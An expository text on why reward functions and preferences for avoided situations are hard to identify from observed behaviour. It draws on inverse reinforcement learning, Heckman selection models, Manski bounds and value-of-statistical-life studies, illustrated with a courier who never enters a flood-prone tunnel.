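An analyst who has only the expert's own log can exclude the true reward function by cautiously using only those in the inner set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with only this log, every reward function in the inner set gives the chosen action at least as much immediate reward as any declined one. This is because, for all the analyst knows, the declined action leads to exactly the same place as the chosen one, and then only the immediate reward could explain the choice. The courier's main road has an immediate reward of 1 and the side road has 3.5, so if the courier had never taken the side road, the inner set would exclude the courier's real reward function.

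The restriction disappears once the analyst knows where the declined action leads, provided it leads somewhere different. Some of the missing knowledge is about the tunnel rather than the courier, so flood records or a water sensor could supply it without anyone driving in.

Real logs are finite, so Lazzati and colleagues also provide an algorithm that uses the data to classify any proposed reward function as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly not feasible, or undecided. They tried it on highway driving data.

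A feasible set excludes any reward function that fails to make the observed behavior optimal, whether it fails by a little or a lot. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, instead measure the shortfall, which is how much more reward the person could have obtained if the proposed reward function were correct. In their example, someone who could have had a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, but the shortfall is only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second.

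A third function gives the muffin 0.99, the soup 1 and the cake 0. Its shortfall is also 0.01, but it ranks the cake and the soup the opposite way from the first function. Lazzati and colleagues consider this the right result, because eating the muffin reveals nothing about how the other two compare. Skalse and Abate prove a similar general result, that optimal behaviour doesn't determine how all policies rank, except in the trivial case of one situation with two actions. That exception doesn't cover the courier, who has three options at the fork alone.

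The graded measure also works for people who don't always choose the best option. The courier sometimes takes the side road and loses about 0.24 a morning on average as a result, so a strict test for optimal behaviour would reject the courier's own reward function. Lazzati and colleagues let the analyst specify a range of shortfalls to expect.

But partial coverage causes the same problem as before. They construct two worlds that are identical along the expert's path and differ only in where a declined action leads. The same reward function has a shortfall of 0 in one world and 1 in the other, and no one could tell from even unlimited data which world the expert is in. So they compute a best and a worst case instead. In the table above, the guess of 12 for a dry trip and −40 for a flooded one has a shortfall between 0 and 2, because a tunnel that never flooded would beat the main road by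 2.

### Predictions that do not require the reward function

An analyst may want only to predict what the courier would do after some change. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much remains undetermined in economists' models of choice over time. In the standard case, one number per situation is left free, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then ask which predictions are the same whatever values the analyst picks for these numbers.

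Every reward function that fits the log implies the same new behaviour if the city closes the side road or changes a reward by a known amount. Suppose a toll lowers the main road's value by 3. That value was 2 higher than the side road's and is now 1 lower, so the main road's share falls from 88% to 27%. The analyst can calculate this without knowing whether the original values were 10 and 8 or 110 and 108, or how much of the main road's appeal lay in the drive itself.

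However, the log doesn't determine the effect of changing rewards by a percentage. Suppose a driver-assistance system halves the reward of driving on each road. Two sets of rewards that fit the original log perfectly imply opposite effects. If the main road's reward is 1 and arriving early is worth 10, the main road's share rises to 96%. If its reward is 5.5 and arriving early is worth 5, the share falls to 73%.

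Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in economic applications. They simulated firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. To estimate such a model, an analyst has to fix the entry costs, the running costs or the scrap value of a closed firm, and usually sets one of them to zero. Setting running costs to zero makes the estimated profits too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to rise to match the observed choices. The model still fits perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, predicting that firms would enter and leave repeatedly to profit from it.

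Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined a model of how American landowners choose between crops and other uses. The model set some of the costs of switching to zero. They tested that assumption using land resale prices and rejected it. The original and corrected models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite changes after a rise in the cost of replanting, which is roughly what a fertiliser tax would cause.

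Two other kinds of prediction generally depend on the free numbers: how people would behave if their actions led to different places, and how one group would behave with another group's rewards. Predicting welfare is harder still, because an analyst may be able to predict what people will do but not how much better or worse off they will be. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only a narrow set of predictions has a single answer, and they study how far one can limit the range of possible answers for the others.

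All these results assume that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the analyst knows that chance. For the tunnel, the analyst has only an upper limit, which is sometimes enough. If the main road closes, the tunnel is worth at most 4.3 and the side road 8, so the courier should enter the tunnel on at most about 2.5% of mornings. But if both roads close and the courier must choose between the tunnel and staying at home, the limit doesn't help, because the courier might enter almost every morning or almost never. The analyst can't predict choices after options are removed if people have never chosen any of those that remain, even though removing options is supposed to be an easy case.

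### Moving to new surroundings

Inferring a reward function is most useful when surroundings change, but that is also when the free numbers cause the most harm. Skalse and Abate first show that the ambiguity is harmless if people follow the noisy choice rule and the machine will act in the same surroundings with the same discount factor. In that case, every reward function that fits people's choices ranks all possible policies in the same order.

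The guarantee no longer holds if the effects of actions change, even slightly and in only one situation. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for those that rank policies identically, to a maximum of 1. In the changed environment, the distance between reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Skalse (2025) illustrates this in a doctoral thesis of the same title, with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each landing. Another gives −1 for landing directly right, and 3 and 1 for the two diagonals. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the grid dries and the robot always lands where it aims, moving right earns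 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

A different discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst adds 900 to the reward of one step and subtracts 1,000 from the next. At a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. At 0.95 they leave a loss of 50, and at 0.85 a gain of 50. Larger additions would leave larger differences, so a machine with a slightly higher discount factor than the courier's could have very different priorities.

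These worst cases show that a guarantee is impossible, but not that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate place no restriction on how strange a reward function can be, and few people would take seriously one that added 900 and then subtracted 1,000 for no apparent reason.

But the problem also arises in the tunnel example, with ordinary numbers. Suppose the tunnel really did flood on half of all mornings before the city installed the pumps, and that the analyst somehow knows a trip was then worth −14 to the courier on average. The earlier values of 12 for a dry trip and −40 for a flooded one fit that average, but so do −8 and −20. With the pumps running, the tunnel is better than the main road under the first pair of values and worth about −8 under the second. The real analyst knows only that the old average was no higher than 4.3.

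## Adding a model of who enters and who stays away

Economists faced a milder version of the tunnel problem in the 1970s, when they tried to estimate what people without jobs could earn. Wage data include only the offers people accept, and people tend to turn down low ones. Suppose two women would each work for 15 an hour or more. One gets an offer of 20 and takes it, while the other gets an offer of 10 and stays at home. A survey then records only the wage of 20, although the average offer was 15.

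Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) recounts that until the early 1970s, researchers almost universally assumed that people with and without recorded wages would earn the same on average, after accounting for characteristics such as schooling. Reuben Gronau challenged that assumption in 1974. James Heckman, in papers of 1974 and 1979, replaced it with a selection model, a joint statistical model of an outcome and whether it is observed.

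The method needs data from some people who enter. The courier has never driven through the tunnel, so suppose other couriers in the city sometimes do, and each gives it a score afterwards. We call this score the courier's liking for the tunnel. Couriers who stay out have a liking too, but their scores are missing not at random, because a low liking keeps them out.

### Two equations and a correction

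Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and another for entry. For the couriers, they might be:

liking = β₀ + β₁ × experience + u

the courier enters if γ₀ + γ₁ × experience + γ₂ × distance + v > 0

Distance is how far the courier lives from the tunnel. The terms u and v stand for everything about a courier that the analyst can't see. If a courier has an unobserved fondness for tunnels, u and v are both likely to be high, so the couriers who enter will like the tunnel more than their experience alone would predict.

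Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two quantities), whatever a courier's experience and distance. If so, the size of the distortion has a formula:

average liking among entrants = β₀ + β₁ × experience + c × λ(t)

Here t is the left-hand side of the entry rule without v, and c measures how closely u and v move together. The correction term λ(t), known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of t. It is close to zero when almost everyone enters, and it grows as entry becomes rarer.

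The analyst first fits the entry equation to all the couriers, including those who stay out, and calculates λ for each entrant. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the entrants' scores on experience and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates c, and the remaining coefficients describe the liking of all couriers.

In the simplest case, experience and distance play no part, and couriers enter only if their liking exceeds 1. Suppose liking is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of couriers then enter, and their average liking is 1.53. The formula gives λ(−1) = 0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53, so an analyst who subtracts this from the entrants' average gets 0, the correct average for all couriers. The other 84% average −0.29, which brings the overall average to 0.

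But no courier with a liking below 1 has scored the tunnel. The recorded scores cover only the right-hand end of the curve, where an analyst can check the normal assumption to some extent. The curve predicts that about 14% of entrants have a liking above 2, and if half of them did, the analyst could reject it. The analyst can't check the rest of the curve this way. In a second city, the same 16% might enter and give the same scores, while the remaining 84% have an average liking of −50 because they are terrified of floods. The average for that whole city would be about −42, but the analyst would have the same data as in the first city and would again report 0. The share who enter and their average of 1.53 come from data, but the average of −0.29 for those who stay away comes entirely from the assumed shape.

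Manski writes that the selection model "trades one set of assumptions for another". Citing work by Ricardo Barros, he points out that neither the model nor the older practice of treating missing scores like recorded ones is a special case of the other. The selection model allows u and v to be related, but Heckman's version also assumes bell curves and straight lines, which the older practice does not. An analyst who adopts it drops one assumption and takes on several, so it is not necessarily the more cautious choice.

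### Factors that change entry but not liking

Distance appears in the entry equation but not in the liking equation. This is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a factor affects who enters a situation but not how good the situation is. Suppose couriers who live further away have to like the tunnel more to bother entering it, and that liking follows the same normal curve at every distance.

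| Where the couriers live | Liking needed to enter | Share who enter | Average liking of entrants | Average liking of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the tunnel | −2 | 97.7% | 0.06 | −2.37 |
| A few streets away | 0 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Across town | 1 | 16% | 1.53 | −0.29 |

The analyst observes only the share of couriers who enter and the entrants' average liking for the tunnel. Entrants from across town like the tunnel more than entrants from a few streets away, and if distance doesn't affect liking, only selection can explain the difference. Assuming a normal curve, these two groups are enough to solve for m, the average liking of all couriers, and c, the strength of the selection effect. The equations are m + 1.53c = 1.53 for the group from across town and m + 0.80c = 0.80 for the nearby group, so c is 1 and m is 0.

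Nearly all the couriers next to the tunnel enter, so their average of 0.06 is already close to the average for everyone, and the curve is almost unnecessary. Economists call this identification at infinity because, in theory, it requires groups whose chance of entering approaches 1, which happens only as t grows without limit. Heckman relied on it in a 1990 paper. The overall average could still be much lower if the remaining 2.3% have an extreme dislike of the tunnel. If their average liking were −1,000, they would pull the overall average down by about 23.

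An exclusion restriction is only as credible as the argument for it. Here the assumption is that how far couriers live from the tunnel is unrelated to how much they like it, but couriers who hate the tunnel may have moved away from it.

Even a valid exclusion restriction may not be enough. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) explains why by counting unknowns. Suppose the analyst wants the share of all couriers with a liking of 2 or less. At any one distance, the analyst observes two numbers, the share who enter and the share of entrants who score 2 or less. But three are unknown: the share of all couriers who score 2 or less, the general tendency to enter, and how closely liking and entry go together around that score. A second distance adds two observed numbers, but also a new tendency to enter and possibly a new link between liking and entry, for a total of four observed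 numbers and five unknowns. To remove one unknown, the paper also assumes that the link is equally strong at both distances. That would be wrong if couriers nearby drifted into the tunnel without thinking while couriers from across town came only because they loved it.

Without any factor like distance, the analyst can separate the effect of experience from the correction only by their shapes, since the first is a straight line and the second is a curve. But the curve is often nearly straight. As t rises from −1 to 0 in two equal steps, λ falls by 0.38 and then by 0.34, so the analyst has only that small difference to work with.

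Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, ask how much can be learned without an exclusion restriction or the assumption of a normal distribution. In their main example, the true difference between two groups is 1, and outcomes are recorded for 69% of one group and 93% of the other. An earlier method by David Lee makes the groups comparable by discarding about a quarter of the better-recorded group, once dropping the highest outcomes and once the lowest, which puts the difference between 0.39 and 1.24. Honoré and Hu narrow this range to between 0.63 and 1.00 by also assuming that the difference is the same for everyone and that the unseen factors have the same distribution in both groups. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) and *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*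 (2024) obtain a single estimate instead of a range by modelling entry more flexibly.

These results are of limited use for the tunnel because they concern differences between groups. They could show that motorcyclists like the tunnel more than van drivers do, but not whether either group likes it at all. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) note that researchers often want the overall level, and that estimating it without an assumed shape generally requires identification at infinity.

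### Worst-case bounds

Manski's own proposal was to stop guessing what the missing values are and to calculate how much they could matter. The average over all couriers is:

share who enter × entrants' average + share who stay out × average of the rest

Only the last item is unknown. If the scale for liking runs from −10 to 10, that item can be anywhere from −10 to 1, because the entry rule implies that couriers who stay out have a liking of at most 1. The average for all couriers therefore lies between 0.24 − 8.41, or about −8.2, and 0.24 + 0.84, or about 1.1. An analyst who doesn't trust the entry rule would have to use 10 instead of 1, which gives an upper limit of about 8.7.

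In general, the width of the bounds is the width of the assumed range multiplied by the share of people nobody observed. Surveying more couriers doesn't narrow them unless a larger share of couriers enter.

Bounds like these can still be useful. Manski applied them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis, in which researchers wanted to know how many had a home six months later. They had interviewed 106 men but could find only 64 of them again, of whom 21 had a home. The share of men with a home was therefore between 20% (21 of 106, if none of the missing men had one) and 59% (63 of 106, if all of them did). For women, with more than half of the sample missing, the bounds were 10% and 65%.

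If liking has no lowest or highest possible value, a few extreme cases can move the average any distance, so the average has no worst-case bounds. Shares always have bounds, and in the courier example the share of couriers with a liking above 2 is between 2.3% and 86%, with no assumption about the scale or the entry rule.

Exclusion restrictions make the bounds much tighter. If distance is unrelated to liking, the bounds for the couriers next to the tunnel apply to everyone. With 97.7% of that group on record, average liking must then lie between −0.17 and 0.28. This calculation assumes that liking falls between −10 and 10, but not that it follows a bell curve.

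### Sensitivity and tipping points

Assuming a normal curve gives a single answer, while the worst-case analysis gives a range that includes some very implausible cities. A sensitivity analysis is an intermediate option that varies the doubtful assumption and records how much the answer changes. In the simple example, where 16% of couriers enter, the doubtful quantity is the average liking among those who stay out.

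| Average liking of those who stay out | Where the figure comes from | Average liking of all couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most the entry rule allows | 1.1 |
| −0.29 | The normal curve | 0 |
| −1.48 | The tipping point for the decision below | −1 |
| −10 | The bottom of the assumed scale | −8.2 |
| −50 | The second city | −42 |

A tipping-point analysis starts from a decision and looks for the assumption that would reverse it. Suppose the city will direct all couriers through the tunnel if their average liking is at least −1. The decision reverses if the couriers who stay out average below −1.48. The analyst can then ask someone who knows the couriers whether those who stay out could plausibly dislike the tunnel that much. The analyst can't answer this from the recorded scores, but it is easier to discuss than whether u and v follow a joint normal distribution.

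Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, developed a systematic version for economists' models of choice. The analyst starts with the usual distribution for the unseen factors, allows every distribution within a chosen distance of it, and computes the smallest and largest predictions that fit the data. As the distance grows, the range of predictions approaches the range obtained with no assumption about the distribution. They warn that predicted choices can be especially sensitive to this assumption because they are often probabilities of rare events that nobody has observed.

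Their warning also applies to the noisy choice rule, which assumes a particular distribution of unseen factors. If a courier chooses only between a main road worth 10 and a side road worth 8, the main road's share is 88% under the rule and 86% under normally distributed noise of the same spread, so it would take a fair amount of data to tell the two apart. If the choice is only between the main road and a tunnel worth 0, the courier enters the tunnel on one morning in 22,000 under the rule and one in about 57 million under normal noise. The limit of 4.3 on the tunnel's value depends on the probabilities that the rule assigns to such rare choices.

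### How far published estimates have moved

Surveys of HIV in Africa offer some of the clearest published comparisons, because researchers have repeatedly changed one assumption at a time. People who suspect they are HIV-positive may refuse a blood test, so the share of positives among those who agree is probably lower than in the whole population.

McGovern and colleagues studied a rural area of South Africa where 45% of women and 33% of men agreed to an HIV test in 2010. They had two candidates for an exclusion restriction. One was the interviewer's identity, since some interviewers are more persuasive than others but can't affect whether someone has HIV. The other was a 50-rand food voucher, which the survey team gave to the first person they met in each household during the last ten weeks. People who received a voucher were more likely to take the test, and a higher share of their tests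 were positive. This suggests that people who took the test because of the voucher were more likely to have HIV than the usual volunteers.

They also compared the normal curve with other joint distributions, and chose among these by how well they fitted the data.

| Estimated share with HIV | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Among those tested | 27% | 16% |
| Filling in missing results from recorded characteristics | 28% | 17% |
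| Normal curve, interviewer | 35% | 20% |
| Normal curve, voucher | 33% | 28% |
| Best-fitting other shape, interviewer | 37% | 21% |
| Best-fitting other shape, voucher | 39% | 33% |
| Worst-case bounds, allowing for sampling error | 12% to 68% | 5% to 73% |

For women, all four corrected estimates are well above the uncorrected one and within six points of each other. This is decent evidence that the uncorrected estimate missed some infections among women who refused. For men, switching from interviewers to vouchers raises the estimate by 8 points under the normal curve and by 12 under the other shapes. Some of that difference is sampling error, since the voucher estimate under the normal curve has a confidence interval from 12% to 43%.

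The assumed shape mattered more in Tanzania. In *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022) tried 19 joint distributions on surveys from seven countries. For Tanzanian men, standard reweighting gave an HIV rate of 3.8%. One group of distributions gave 4 to 5%, and another, which fitted better, gave 6 to 8%. The best-fitting one gave 7.9%, about twice the reweighted figure, even though 84% of the men had taken the test. For that to be right, roughly a third of the untested men would have to be HIV-positive. Palma and colleagues accept that they may have specified the model wrongly, and they call their exclusion restriction "conceptually untestable". It could fail if, for example, supervisors sent their best interviewers to the most difficult areas.

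Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, are more optimistic and conclude that the method is fairly robust. They reproduced an earlier result for Zambian men, whose estimated rate rose from 12% to 20% after correction. They then built a second version of the correction that treats people who couldn't be found differently from people who refused. The two versions agreed to within about one percentage point in nearly every survey, with the largest gap among men in Swaziland, at 26.6% against 23.9%. However, both versions assume normally distributed errors, so their agreement is little evidence of what a different error distribution would have given.

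Economists have had similar trouble with the problem they started from, women's wages, where they disagree even about the direction of the correction. Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008), in *Selection, investment, and women's relative wages over time*, used both Heckman's two-step method and identification at infinity to study American women's wages. They found that in the 1970s women who worked full-time had lower earning power than those who didn't, and that by the 1990s the reverse was true. They attribute most of the apparent narrowing of the gender pay gap to this change in who worked. *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force* instead finds that correcting for selection makes the narrowing larger. It estimates that the gap in median pay shrank by 0.378 log points between 1981 and 2015, a rise of about 46% in women's median pay relative to men's. The two studies cover different years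 and use different surveys, so method may not explain the whole disagreement.

### When nobody enters

In all of these surveys, at least a third of the people had a recorded outcome. If no courier in the city has ever used the tunnel, there are no scores for the outcome equation and no way to estimate c. There is also no group of couriers that almost always enters.

Assuming that liking follows a normal curve can't make up for this. Suppose 1,000 couriers have each had one chance to enter and none did, and that, as before, a courier enters only if their liking is above 1. The chance of entry is then probably below 0.3%, which on a normal curve puts the average liking below the threshold by at least 2.75 times the spread. But the spread is unknown, because the analyst would estimate it from scores, and there are no scores if nobody enters. If the spread is 1, the average liking is at most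 about −1.7, and if it is 100, the average is at most about −274.

Manski's bounds still work when nobody enters, but they add little to the analyst's assumptions. The average lies within the assumed range and no higher than the entry threshold, so a scale from −10 to 10 gives bounds of −10 and 1. Similarly, if an analyst assumes that the tunnel's value to the original courier lies between −1,000 and 20, the 1,000 mornings lower the upper limit to 4.3 but leave the lower limit at the assumed −1,000.

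## Finding choices that put a price on the avoided situation

The courier's refusals put an upper limit on the tunnel's value but no lower one. Choices outside the tunnel can provide a lower limit when the courier gives something up to reduce the risk of ending up inside.

Suppose the main road runs past the mouth of the tunnel, and on flood days there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the water sweeps the van into it. A bridge avoids that stretch but takes a little longer, which makes the trip worth 1 less to the courier. On flood days when the bridge is open, the courier uses it. When the bridge is closed, the only safe route is the side road, which is worth 2 less than the main road, and the courier takes the main road despite the risk.

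Let L be the loss from being swept into the tunnel. An exact optimiser pays a cost c to remove a probability p of that loss only if:

p × L ≥ c, so L ≥ c / p

Refusing to give something up to avoid the risk reverses the inequality. The trips over the bridge imply a loss of at least 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, and the refusal to take the side road implies a loss of at most 2 / 0.001 = 2,000. An ordinary trip on the main road is worth 10, so being swept into the tunnel is worth between −1,990 and −990.

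This range is enough to settle one of the decisions that the log of tunnel trips left open. If both roads close on a flood day and staying at home is worth −50, the machine should stay at home, provided that driving into a flooded tunnel is about as bad as being swept into one. The range doesn't apply to a dry tunnel, which might still be pleasant.

### What the price depends on

The courier acts on the risk they believe they face, and that belief may be wrong. If they think the chance of being swept in is 1 in 100, the same choices imply a loss between 100 and 200. The choices show only that the believed risk multiplied by the loss is between 1 and 2, so an analyst who uses the wrong risk will misestimate the loss by the same factor.

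Some decisions stay the same despite such an error. If the loss is 100 to 200, the flooded tunnel is worth between −190 and −90, which is still worse than staying at home. This conclusion would be in doubt only if the courier believed the risk was above about 1 in 60. An analyst could ask the courier to estimate the risk, or put up a sign with the measured risk and see whether they keep using the bridge.

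People may also give small probabilities too much weight even when they know the correct figure. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of choice under risk. The sign would not help if a courier read "1 in 1,000" but reacted as if it were 1 in 100, because he would make the same choices as a courier who believed the risk was 1 in 100.

A noisy chooser doesn't give such clean limits, because a single trip over the bridge could be an accident. But how often they take each road can give an estimate of the loss instead of a range. On ordinary days, the logarithm of the ratio of the main road's share to the side road's is 2. On flood days with the bridge closed, the risk lowers the main road's value by L / 1,000, so the logarithm falls by the same amount. If the main road's share drops from 88% to 62%, the logarithm falls to 0.5, so L is 1,500. With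 100 such days, the sampling error would be about 400 in either direction.

The flood must change the courier's exposure to the tunnel and nothing else about how good the roads are. This is an exclusion restriction, like the one for distance. If rain also makes the main road 0.5 less pleasant than the side road, the tunnel accounts for only 1 of the 1.5 fall. The true loss would then be 1,000, and the analyst's estimate would be 500 too high.

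The risk must also be large enough to affect choices noticeably. If it were one in a million, a loss of 1,500 would lower the main road's value by only 0.0015. The analyst would need more than 200 million flood days to estimate the loss as precisely as before.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments use the same division to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $10 million for one extra expected death, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. In practice, they regress wages on death rates across many jobs, adjusting for schooling, industry and other differences.

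The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million at 2024 prices before any adjustment for rising incomes. Britain's figure for road deaths is much lower, at a little over £2 million, and comes from surveys about road safety rather than from wages. Differences in income explain only part of that gap, so the choice of method probably matters a great deal.

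Workers who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs. In the example, workers who accept the extra $1,000 value avoiding the risk at no more than $10 million per expected death, while those who turn the job down value avoiding it at $10 million or more. For people who always avoid dangerous work, the wage premium therefore gives only a minimum for how much they value avoiding the risk.

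Two studies suggest that this sorting matters. Viscusi and Hersch (2001), in *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers*, found that smokers chose riskier jobs than non-smokers but received less extra pay for the risk. DeLeire, Khan and Timmins (2013), in *Roy Model Sorting and Nonrandom Selection in the Valuation of a Statistical Life*, corrected for how workers sort themselves into occupations and got estimates three to four times as large as those from the usual method.

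Misjudged risks distort these figures just as they distort the courier's. If workers accept $1,000 for an extra risk that they believe is 1 in 20,000, their choice implies a value of $20 million. If the risk is really 1 in 10,000, an analyst using the official statistics would calculate only $10 million. When workers overestimate the risk, the analyst's figure is too high instead. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

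These figures are prices for small changes in risk. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not normally accept $10 million for certain death. A machine could reasonably use the courier's loss of 1,000 to 2,000 to choose between routes with small flood risks, but that figure is a weaker guide to what the courier would give up to escape certain entry.

### Designing the surroundings

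The flood days offered informative choices by chance. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an analyst could learn by designing the environment. Two reward functions that differ in more than their zero point and units lead to different behaviour in at least one environment, so a suitable experiment can tell them apart.

They first imagine an experimenter who can change where every action leads. The experimenter offers the person pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. For each remaining situation, the person then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble with a chance α of the worst situation and 1 − α of the best. The experimenter raises α if the person gambles and lowers it if they stay, halving the range of possible values each time, until the person is nearly indifferent.

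Suppose the courier's best situation is a day off, worth 20, the worst is a flooded tunnel, worth −1,490, and the main road is worth 10. The courier is indifferent between the main road and a gamble that gives a 0.66% chance of the tunnel and otherwise the day off, because 20 − 0.0066 × 1,510 is about 10. If the analyst fixes the day off at 20 and the main road at 10, halving the possible range for that probability ten times places the tunnel's value between about −1,690 and −1,440.

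The courier would refuse eight of the ten gambles and accept two, which have a 0.39% and a 0.59% chance of leading to the flooded tunnel. If the choices are real, the experiment has nearly a 1% chance of sending the courier there.

The method needs few experiments because one environment can test many situations at once. With d situations and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d / ε. Amin and Singh acknowledge that complete control over the environment is unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions even if the person behaved in the least informative way.

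They tested it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. After one maze, the error was above 5 even with the best of the settings they tried.

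In this test, the experimenter saw what the agent would do from every square, including squares it would never reach. For the courier, this would mean knowing what they would do inside the tunnel.

### What two environments must have in common, and how they must differ

Cao and colleagues showed that observing a noisy chooser in two environments can be enough to determine its reward function except for a constant, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the future counts. The reward function must be the same in both environments, which gives n × k equations in 2n unknown values for n situations with k actions each.

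Changing the discount factor can separate the two earlier accounts of the main road. In the first, the road has a reward of 1 and an early arrival is worth 10. In the second, the road has a reward of 5.5 and the arrival is worth only 5. Suppose a second courier has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5. For this courier, the side road is worth 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. The main road is also worth 6 under the first account, so the courier should split their trips evenly. Under the second account it is worth 8, so the courier should choose the main road 88% of the time.

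To reveal preferences about an avoided situation, the change must also connect that situation to a choice the analyst can observe. Changing the courier's discount factor or adding a third road would reveal nothing new about a locked tunnel. A flood helps because the courier knows that it gives some actions a chance of leading to the tunnel.

Even then, the flood lets the analyst value only the whole episode that follows. To value its parts separately, the analyst needs choices that affect some outcomes but not others. Suppose the courier pays 0.2 on flood days for waterproof crates, which would save the parcels but not the van. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the courier must value avoiding the loss of the parcels at 200 or more.

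Two environments can satisfy these conditions and still be too similar to be useful. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies firms that decide whether to enter a market where a rival may also be active. A researcher can learn how much the rival matters by comparing markets where the rival behaves differently. Rival entry rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% can be different enough to identify this effect in theory, but when the differences shrink to a tenth of their size, the researcher needs about 100 times as much data, even in the simplest case.

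They illustrate this with two US airlines, American and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter in their data, so there was little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the most precisely estimated effect of the rival had an uncertainty range almost six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the uncertainty to the width of the observed range would take about 35 times as much information.

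Data from different people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines data from several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. It keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit, so adding a person can only shrink the set. One of its guarantees holds even if nobody is near-perfect, as long as the group covers enough of the situations. A reckless courier who sometimes enters the tunnel could therefore be more informative than another careful one, if both have the same values and the analyst can say how reckless the first one is.

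### Reading a skipped reward as a prohibition

Robotics researchers often infer prohibitions from the rewards that people pass up. If a person could have gained c by going through a situation but avoided it, they must see the situation as a loss of at least c. This is the earlier calculation with p equal to 1. Constraint inference goes further and treats the situation as forbidden, which amounts to assuming that the loss is infinite.

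Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the analyst already knows the reward function. In their model, a person chooses among the permitted routes according to the noisy choice rule. Forbidding a route that nobody used makes the observed routes more probable, and the increase is largest when the model had given the forbidden route a high probability.

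If the analyst could forbid anything, the best fit would always come from forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping when the fit improves by less than a threshold, usually 0.1. Forbidding the tunnel improves the fit by log(1/p), where p is the share of trips the model would otherwise expect on the two roads. The result depends heavily on the value the analyst assumes for the tunnel.

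| Assumed value of the tunnel | Expected share of trips through it | Improvement from forbidding it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 87% | 2.02 | Forbidden |
| 8 | 11% | 0.11 | Forbidden |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.016 | Not forbidden |
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.00004 | Not forbidden |

Suppose the tunnel is open to everyone, and the courier stays out because dark tunnels are unpleasant, so its true value is 0. An analyst who looks only at travel time might assume a value of 12 and conclude that a rule keeps the courier out. The error in the assumed reward then appears in the results as a prohibition that doesn't exist.

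The row for 6 has a different problem. A value of 6 is almost impossible to reconcile with 1,000 mornings without a trip, so the assumed value or the list of permitted routes must be wrong. But Scobee and Sastry deliberately chose a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of observations, so their algorithm adds no prohibition.

They first tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 recorded journeys. It found several prohibitions but missed some that made little difference, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left when the goal was to the right. It produced fewer false prohibitions when given more journeys or a higher threshold. With fewer than ten journeys and a very low threshold, it matched the data closely but produced many false prohibitions.

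They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there, instead of assuming it. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden. The equivalent for the courier would be a log from before the tunnel began to flood, which would show how much the courier liked the tunnel when it was safe.

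The method also requires that nobody in the data ever breaks the rule. A single accidental trip through the tunnel would stop the algorithm from forbidding it, even if the courier avoided it on the other 999 mornings.

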